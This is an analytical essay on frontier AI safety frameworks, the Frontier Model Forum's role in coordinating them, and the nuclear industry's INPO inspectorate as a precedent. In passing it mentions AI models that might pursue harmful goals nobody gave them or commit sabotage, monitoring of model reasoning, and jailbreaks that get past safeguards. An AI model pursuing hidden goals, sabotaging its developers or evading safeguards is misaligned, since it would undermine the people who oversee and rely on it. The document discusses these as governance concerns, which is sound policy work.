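# Coordinating frontier AI developers' safety frameworks through industry bodies

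## What safety frameworks, national plans and industry bodies are

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and commits, more or less firmly, to a response if a model has them. These companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an association funded by several large developers, records that sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul that month, and it later counted twelve published frameworks.

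Each company chose which dangers to cover, set its own thresholds, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The Forum finds broad agreement on the outline of a framework and "significant variation" in how companies carry it out. Governments have begun to make national plans, which state who must do what to prevent and respond to severe harm from AI. A plan may be a single document or may be spread across several laws and agreements. Whether an industry body could coordinate the companies' frameworks and link them to a national plan depends first on what the frameworks contain.

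### From threat to decision

Developers begin a framework by identifying threats, which are particular ways a model could help cause a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Political persuasion was on the list until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it because it fit the criteria poorly.

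To test a model, OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses a request and gives it the best software tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and decides in advance what score on each one it will take as a sign of danger. If doubt remains, it can add slower work such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

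The company uses the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists thresholds first among the elements shared by the twelve policies it compares. Measurement alone rarely settles whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some tests can show that a model falls short of a threshold but not that it has reached it, so OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic (2026) had a similar difficulty in February with Claude Opus 4.6, which it judged to be below its threshold for automated AI research. It wrote that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would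 like".

The threshold determines which safeguards a company applies. Some guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or limiting access to people the company has vetted. Others guard against the model itself, in case it pursues harmful goals that nobody gave it. Security controls protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

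People who work for OpenAI or sit on its board then make the decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further requirement that a model pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its release to the public.

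### Three frameworks side by side

OpenAI has two levels in each area. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent, and safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI plans no release. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model, working without human help, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only the goal. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

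That rule was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That is much less than a halt. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and set out safeguards for release. OpenAI can fairly answer that its halt clause lapses once it has specified Critical safeguards, but because OpenAI writes that standard itself, it also decides how long any halt lasts. By 1 September, OpenAI was also rewriting the whole framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,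 Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The other two thresholds concern AI systems in a position to commit sabotage and the automation of research, and there is no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

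For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone. The two lists are nearly the same for CB-1 but differ for CB-2. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its present protections to more uses and share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers, while its recommendation for the industry would probably mean security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic mostly recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. Earlier versions listed the controls for each level, but Anthropic came to find such lists too rigid.

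Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches these levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard, but calls the section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

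### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer finishes a model that, given tools and a one-line goal, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human guidance. It can also take a science graduate through making and releasing a known pathogen with catastrophic potential, but it cannot replace a leading specialist in designing a new one or run a laboratory by itself. It helps with AI research but does not greatly speed it up.

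| Company | Biological ability | Cyber ability | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: safeguards before release | Critical: halt until a standard exists, then safeguards during development | Stop, add safeguards, then ship |
| Anthropic | CB-1: present protections against weapons use | No threshold | Ship with biological safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level, if reviewers judge that severe harm could follow without protections | The same judgement | Ship once an internal body approves the case for safety |

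No threshold in Anthropic's policy requires the company to hold such a model back because of its cyber ability. Anthropic could well do so anyway, and since April 2026 its policy has explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it sees fit. It might also have to argue that the model would not commit sabotage, if its staff relied on the model heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems. The last step in the entry for Google DeepMind is based on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas reports that a designated internal body must approve a documented safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before broad release.

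No conversion table between OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels would work, because the two companies apply different criteria to the same biological capabilities. If a model with laboratory equipment can produce a known, legally controlled pathogen from start to finish without a human, OpenAI counts that as Critical, but Anthropic keeps it at CB-1 because the pathogen is not new. A model that helps an expert develop a new agent, but cannot take an expert's place, can also be Critical at OpenAI, yet it falls short of Anthropic's CB-2. The baseline years differ too. For its High level, OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools of 2021, whereas Anthropic compares CB-2 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

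### Vocabulary, thresholds and actions

An industry body could try to reconcile these documents by aligning their terms, their thresholds, or what companies do once a model crosses a threshold.

Vocabulary is the easiest part of safety frameworks to align, and it can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3. Its description of Tier 3 in cybersecurity matches the description of "Critical" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, so a glossary would be enough to align the two terms. A glossary would not align the thresholds for harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. If an industry body standardised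 the phrase "severe harm" without agreeing on a threshold, the frameworks would look more alike than they are.

Thresholds are harder to reconcile because the companies have different views of where danger begins. OpenAI describes what a model can do. Anthropic, for CB-2, asks which human expert the model makes unnecessary, and Google DeepMind asks what harm could follow without protections. Numerical thresholds differ too. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for overall AI progress at twice its fastest extended pace without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration looks likely. If both baselines were the same, a company moving at three times that pace could meet Anthropic's threshold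 without showing OpenAI's sign.

The public has most reason to care about companies' actions. Two companies could adopt the same glossary and thresholds, and one could still halt where the other publishes an argument for going ahead and releases its model. Actions are also the most delicate subject for competitors to agree on, because a common rule on when to halt would also affect when products reach customers. An industry body might therefore make a lot of progress on shared terms and tests without changing what companies do.

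### Clauses that depend on rivals

Companies' actions are also hard to align because companies have made their own rules depend on each other's conduct. Anthropic's policy is the clearest example. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which made competitors' conduct a central consideration.

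Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers' actions together. If a careful developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. A pause by one company could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change, but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument has force, but it assumes that a pause would not influence competitors or governments.

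The remaining pledge applies in two situations, and only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to put significant effort into catching up, though not necessarily by delaying, when a rival adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost.

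OpenAI's clause, by contrast, says that it may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the lower that limit is. ConductAtlas reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely, but this does not by itself release the company from any commitment.

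Together, these clauses resemble what game theorists call an assurance problem, in which each party would accept the burden of caution if it were confident that the others would too, and otherwise settles for less. The fit is imperfect because companies sometimes stop alone, though they choose when and for how long. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in November it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without waiting for anyone else.

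Companies lack the reliable knowledge of one another that they need to apply these clauses. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether its conditions hold. An industry body could help fill this gap without a new law. If it could establish, to a standard its members trusted, how well each of them protects its models, promises that now have no effect for lack of evidence could start to bind them.

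### What a national plan adds

Even if every developer had a matching framework, there would still be gaps that only a government can fill, such as the lack of common triggers. Under a national plan, the same capability triggers the same duties whoever built the model, even if the developer has published no framework or has just rewritten its own. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were sensible fixes, but a rule that the developer can revise every few weeks is a poor trigger for anyone else's emergency plan.

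A safety framework also cannot create a legal duty to notify. Because OpenAI thought openness was important, it told the public about Astra's possible Critical rating within a day of reaching that conclusion, but another company might have waited. A framework can include a promise to disclose, but it cannot give officials a right to be told, set a deadline the company cannot extend, or require a second company to report what it has noticed about the first. When OpenAI reports incidents to authorities, its legal framework ties the deadlines to applicable laws.

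The plan also needs an authority that acts when a firm does not. Inside a company, executives and directors make the final decision, and the framework has no further step if they misjudge a model. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. How much detail such an authority should prescribe is debatable. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises governments to begin mostly with broad principles and close oversight, and to move towards specific rules as they build expertise. It reasons that safety practices are still immature, and that regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed instructions for it. If that is right, someone else has to supply the detail for some years, and an industry body is an obvious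 candidate.

Industry bodies, which competing firms set up or fund to establish common practice among themselves, vary widely in power. The weakest share information and publish advice that members may ignore. Among the strongest are self-regulatory organisations, which have legal power over their members and make rules under the supervision of a government agency. Some proposals would instead have independent verifiers, licensed or registered by a government, examine developers' safety practices. These arrangements differ mainly in who can compel whom and who sees the evidence.

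### Three hazards

Cartel risk is the danger that competitors who coordinate on safety also restrict output, innovation or entry. An agreement to delay a dangerous model keeps a product off the market, and an expensive common standard can shut out a smaller firm that would have been safe without it. Both can happen without the participants intending them. Antitrust law applies to such agreements even when the companies have good motives.

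Information asymmetry means that one party knows facts about risk that the others cannot check. A developer knows more than the government does about what its model can do, how thoroughly its staff tested it and which results they left out. Rival developers cannot inspect each other's work, so each must guess whether the others keep their promises. A developer can also withhold the same information from an industry body that it would withhold from a regulator, and may do so more readily because its competitors sit on the body's board.

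Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to favour the interests of the firms it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because an agency that gets its experts, tests and vocabulary from the industry may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. An industry body is vulnerable from the start, because the firms it is supposed to restrain fund it and usually choose its leaders.

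## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first safety framework. In May 2024 the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining, and called itself the only industry-supported body devoted to the safety of frontier models.

### Governance and money

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three tasks: identifying best practice and supporting standards, advancing safety research, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks. None of these tasks authorises it to give its members orders. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, though it says it does not lobby. Its members' fees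 fund it.

The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, reports to an operating board made up of staff from the member companies. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Most work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders had also planned an advisory board, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). In September 2024 the Forum still promised one on its website, with leaders from across the AI field. By September 2026 it had removed that promise and described only the operating board.

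The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member if all six paid equally. That is enough for expert meetings and reports, but hardly enough for regular inspections of six large developers.

The four founding members and several philanthropies contributed to a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on the practical problems of working with viruses, and made it available to companies' safety teams and regulators. Companies can all use such a test without first agreeing on which score is dangerous, so it may be one of the easier ways to align their frameworks.

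### Members and outsiders

To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, it must also acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must support outside evaluations and promise at least three years of funding. These admission conditions include no procedure for suspending or expelling a member that later weakens or ignores its guidelines.

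Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted twelve published frameworks, six from its members and six from Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI.

The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, and all Chinese developers were outside it. Yet the Forum's definition of a frontier model is broad enough to include some of their models, since it covers any model that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least twelve months. That month, Meserole told a US House subcommittee that the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*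 (2026). A developer that close behind would probably meet the capability requirement, though it might fail the safety ones.

These absences limit what the Forum can do about the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that depend on what rivals do. Even if the Forum could assure its members that all six were being careful, it could not assure them that xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek was.

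### What the reports settle

The Forum's work on frameworks consists mainly of publications. Its *Publications* page listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. The technical reports cover capability assessments (April 2025), thresholds and mitigations (both June 2025), third-party assessments (August 2025) and cyber risks (February 2026). The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page states the more ambitious aim of standardising test protocols, reporting requirements and measures of capability. The Forum argues that if companies put their frameworks into practice in similar ways, outsiders could compare assurances across companies.

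So far, the Frontier Model Forum's reports mostly describe what companies do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is a snapshot of the main testing techniques in use or under development, and the Forum states that it does not describe any single organisation's methods. Readers therefore cannot tell which members use which techniques, and the report does not commit members to using any of them.

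The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) outlines current approaches to sorting risks and setting thresholds, which gives companies a common way to describe what they do. It also shows where agreement stops, because it leaves open the choice of baseline, the situation without the model against which a developer measures the added danger. Suppose that novices complete a difficult laboratory step 10% of the time with a search engine, 25% with last year's public AI models, and 30% with the new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with the search engine but adds little compared with last year's models. The same model could therefore cross a threshold of "significant" help under one baseline and fall short under the other.

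The Forum called this an open question that might benefit from harmonised practice. Its members have continued to answer it separately, and a year after the report, OpenAI's and Anthropic's baselines were still two years apart. The Forum also leaves open how much risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, and says this needs broad public discussion. An association of six companies is right not to decide that for everyone else, but in the meantime each member is deciding it alone.

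The members have come closest to a common threshold in biology. The Forum held regular meetings between their staff and outside biosafety experts, which informed its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum's annual report describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, at which a model's abilities may require further tests, stronger safeguards or both. The word "may" leaves the response to the developer. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern help for people without specialist skills, though the two companies' higher levels still differ. OpenAI published the current version of its High level in April 2025, a month before the brief, so the Forum may have recorded an agreement that already existed.

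Another brief from 2025 sorts information about developers' biological tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private. This is useful for a national plan, because a government that wants test results must also decide who can safely read them.

The 2026 briefs cover newer problems, such as whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, how to test models in several languages, and how to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Meserole (2026) summarised the brief on agents in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to the House subcommittee. Developers need to protect the model, the software built around it, the environment in which it runs and the tools it can use. For riskier uses, he suggested that no single agent should be able to access private data, read untrusted material and communicate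 with the outside world at the same time. This precaution makes an agent less useful, and each company decides how much usefulness to give up.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

By late November 2026 the Forum had released a common rating scale for jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The lack of such a scale had caused problems in June, when Anthropic's model Fable went offline after Amazon, a fellow Forum member, had reportedly found a jailbreak. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that a week later outsiders did not know whether the flaw was severe, or even whether it was a jailbreak. When Anthropic made the model available again, it published an early draft of its own severity scale, which it had worked on with partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

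*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks that could aid cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use the technique, and how easily someone could discover it. The combined scores place the jailbreak in a tier. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is accepting comments until 21 December. Executives from five members praised the scale in the announcement, which has no statement from Meta.

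Two companies could use this scale to agree that a flaw is serious and that they should fix it before less serious ones. But the announcement doesn't set a deadline for the repair or a rating at which a company must withdraw its model.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and restricted to members. They may share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of poisoning training data; threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own. The Forum had already tried something similar on a small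 scale, when it alerted other firms' researchers to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports.

The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, testing models, improving safeguards and writing internal safety policies. If Microsoft shared a new jailbreak, for example, Google could try it on its own models, train them to resist it and watch for users attempting it. It could not use the information to make a product more attractive to customers.

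Almost a year into the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information of these kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures on how many items members exchanged, which companies supplied them or how quickly anyone acted on a warning. In May the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", without naming any.

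Security concerns explain some of this lack of public information, since publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of exchanges without helping them. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether members use the channel every day or hardly at all.

A more serious gap is that members are not asked to disclose how well they protect their models or whether they have followed their frameworks, and the agreement's permitted uses of information do not include checking on a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI would need this information to apply the clauses in their frameworks that depend on what rivals do.

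Governments don't take part either. The founders gave the Forum a mandate to share information with governments as well as among companies, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. Some developers have separate voluntary channels to CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. A warning could therefore reach all six members without reaching an official, unless a member chose to pass it on.

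### Whether voluntary sharing is enough

In his testimony, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones. He argued that the cyber abilities of recent models had followed a trend visible for nearly two years and should not have surprised anyone. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. He said at the hearing that members had discussed how to recognise unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, but had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns.

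Trusted channels do take time to build, but this advice benefits an organisation that runs one. Meserole also cites a draft standard from INCITS, an American standards body for information technology, on managing the risks particular to frontier AI. A finished standard would give regulators and customers a fixed text to hold companies to, which the Forum's descriptions of current practice do not.

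Two members of the subcommittee objected to voluntary arrangements. Hendrix records that Representative Seth Magaziner said the country was lucky that Anthropic warned the government and major companies before making Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, more widely available. Under a voluntary scheme, he said, everyone was "just crossing our fingers" that the next developer would do the same. Representative Delia Ramirez called for legal rules "with real consequences". Neither was speaking about the Forum, but their objection applies to it because it has no stated power to order a test, delay a release or fine a member. Any stricter rule would have to come from its board, where only the companies that the rule would restrict have seats.

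In its May brief, the Forum argues that sharing information quickly loses its value if participants fear a penalty from a regulator, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. The list of permitted uses is meant to reduce that fear by barring members from using a disclosure against the company that made it. The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined kind of event, usually because the law requires it. Companies would say less in a discussion if joining it could trigger a legal duty to report.

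This reasoning is persuasive for jailbreaks and attackers. A technique that works on one company's model may work on another's, so everyone gains from an early warning and the company that gives it loses little. A company that delays a release, however, loses sales that its rivals may pick up, and confidentiality does not prevent that loss. The rule that makes a company willing to admit a weakness also prevents other members from using the admission to hold the company to its framework.

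The protection covers what members do with information they receive under the agreement, but it does not bind courts or regulators, which is presumably why Meserole asked Congress for clarity about disclosure. The published terms also do not prevent a member from independently examining a rival's model and sharing the result elsewhere. Nothing indicates that Amazon's reported finding about Fable went through the Forum. Three of the Forum's members are now planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which suggests that they too want something the Forum does not provide.

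### Whether any framework changed

There is no public evidence that any member changed its safety framework because of the Forum. In its annual report, the Forum claims a "key role" in pioneering frameworks, but it does not identify a threshold or safeguard that a company added on its advice. The commitments companies made in Seoul explain the spread of frameworks at least as well as Forum membership does. Members must publish guidelines for managing risk, and Amazon and Meta now have frameworks, but both joined in the same month as the Seoul commitments. Six companies outside the Forum also published frameworks.

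Influence of this kind would be hard to see from outside. The Forum draws on its members' experts, who may also help write their companies' frameworks, so ideas can pass between the Forum and the frameworks without any record. The sharing agreement explicitly allows members to use what they learn in their internal policies.

But members' frameworks show that the Forum's publications do little to bind them. In February 2026, every member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In July, Anthropic's policy had no equivalent to the cyber threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra in August.

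## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

American utilities that ran nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO sends inspectors into every member's plants and grades what they find. The Frontier Model Forum lacks the means to look inside its members' operations.

### One accident threatened every operator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to a report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The Nuclear Regulatory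 Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close, kept all its powers, and INPO's job was to hold plants to a standard above the legal minimum.

The utilities were also protecting themselves. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators contribute when the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog sharply critical of the NRC, argues that the industry grasped only after Three Mile Island that this made each plant an insurer of all the others. The plants shared a public reputation too. Camacho (2026) recalls in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany phased out nuclear power and an expected revival in the United States stalled. A utility with a spotless record could lose its plants because of carelessness at a company it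 had no way to check. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of the industry's transformation, takes its title from this predicament.

### How INPO learns what a plant is like

INPO evaluates plants against written objectives for how they should run and lets each utility decide how to meet them. In 1991 its teams evaluated each plant about every 17 months. The teams include people from other plants, who know from their own work what a well-run shift looks like. INPO had 300 staff in January 2026, plus about 60 on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

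At the end of a visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's senior executives, and INPO gives the plant an overall grade on a scale where 5 is the worst. If the grade is poor, INPO sends a smaller team back to check progress and may hold the next full evaluation sooner.

INPO shows its grades to other chief executives but not to the public. Reliabilityweb, a trade publication, describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference in which chief executives see a ranking from best to worst. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, and that those with poor plants have to answer for them there. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he was always clear about what was going on at his company's nuclear plant, but less so about its coal-fired ones.

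INPO also warns members about faults that may exist at more than one plant. In February 1990, for example, it alerted them to problems with a type of relief valve.

Insurers give the grades financial weight. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is owned by its policyholders, covers utilities for property damage and the cost of replacement power. NEIL's members must join INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout's paper on what AI policy can learn from nuclear insurance. NEIL also receives INPO's evaluation reports, so a utility cannot easily hide a bad grade from its property insurer. In 1991, the insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive these reports.

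Under the NRC's 1990 procedures, the inspectors it stations at each plant had to read INPO's evaluation reports and check that the utility had reported every significant safety problem to the NRC. They could not copy the reports or base enforcement on them. INPO argued that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement rests on similar reasoning, but no government inspector reads what its members share.

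INPO's secrecy kept some safety warnings from the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 safety notices a year, but about a dozen times in two years it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even in those cases.

### When breaking a rule pays

This invented example illustrates how inspection and insurance work together. Suppose a utility gains 10 by breaking a safety rule, perhaps by postponing a repair, and loses 40 if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected loss is 40*p*. A company that thinks only of money will comply if 40*p* is greater than 10, so *p* must exceed one in four. The figures in the table are illustrative.

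| Arrangement | Gain | Loss if caught | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors alone | 10 | 40 | 15% | 6 | Breaks the rule |
| Peer inspectors added | 10 | 40 | 30% | 12 | Complies |
| No peer inspectors, but an insurer adds 40 in higher premiums | 10 | 80 | 15% | 12 | Complies |
| Peer inspectors, but an insurer pays half the loss and asks no questions | 10 | 20 | 30% | 6 | Breaks the rule |

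Peer inspectors raise the chance of detection. An insurer that charges careless companies more raises the loss, and with a loss of 80 the company complies once the chance of detection exceeds one in eight. But insurance can also create moral hazard, as in the last row, because a company that doesn't bear the full cost of its carelessness has less reason to be careful.

The table assumes that whoever detects a violation can impose a heavy penalty, but INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. If the only penalty for a bad grade is some embarrassment, counted as 5 in these units, the company gains by breaking the rule even if INPO is certain to notice.

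### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, tolerated poor grades from INPO for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board, and the utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and met him privately in April 1986. At the next evaluation, in October, the grade improved slightly, to 4.

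On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping in the control room. They had been doing so for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. INPO's inspectors had seen weak supervision and poor attitudes, but the NRC learned about the sleeping from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to management, without result. In the company's interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

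The engineers worked alongside the operators on every shift, whereas INPO's full team came about once a year. People who propose placing outside evaluators inside AI companies want them to have a position like the engineers'.

INPO pressed much harder after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's approach had not fundamentally changed, and that its recovery plan might win the NRC's approval without producing lasting improvement. In September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When the company refused to let INPO see the interviews, Pate called and argued until it agreed. His letter in January described the operators' conduct as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held head office responsible. He also asked the company to send copies to the NRC, to NEIL and to the utilities that owned part of the plant.

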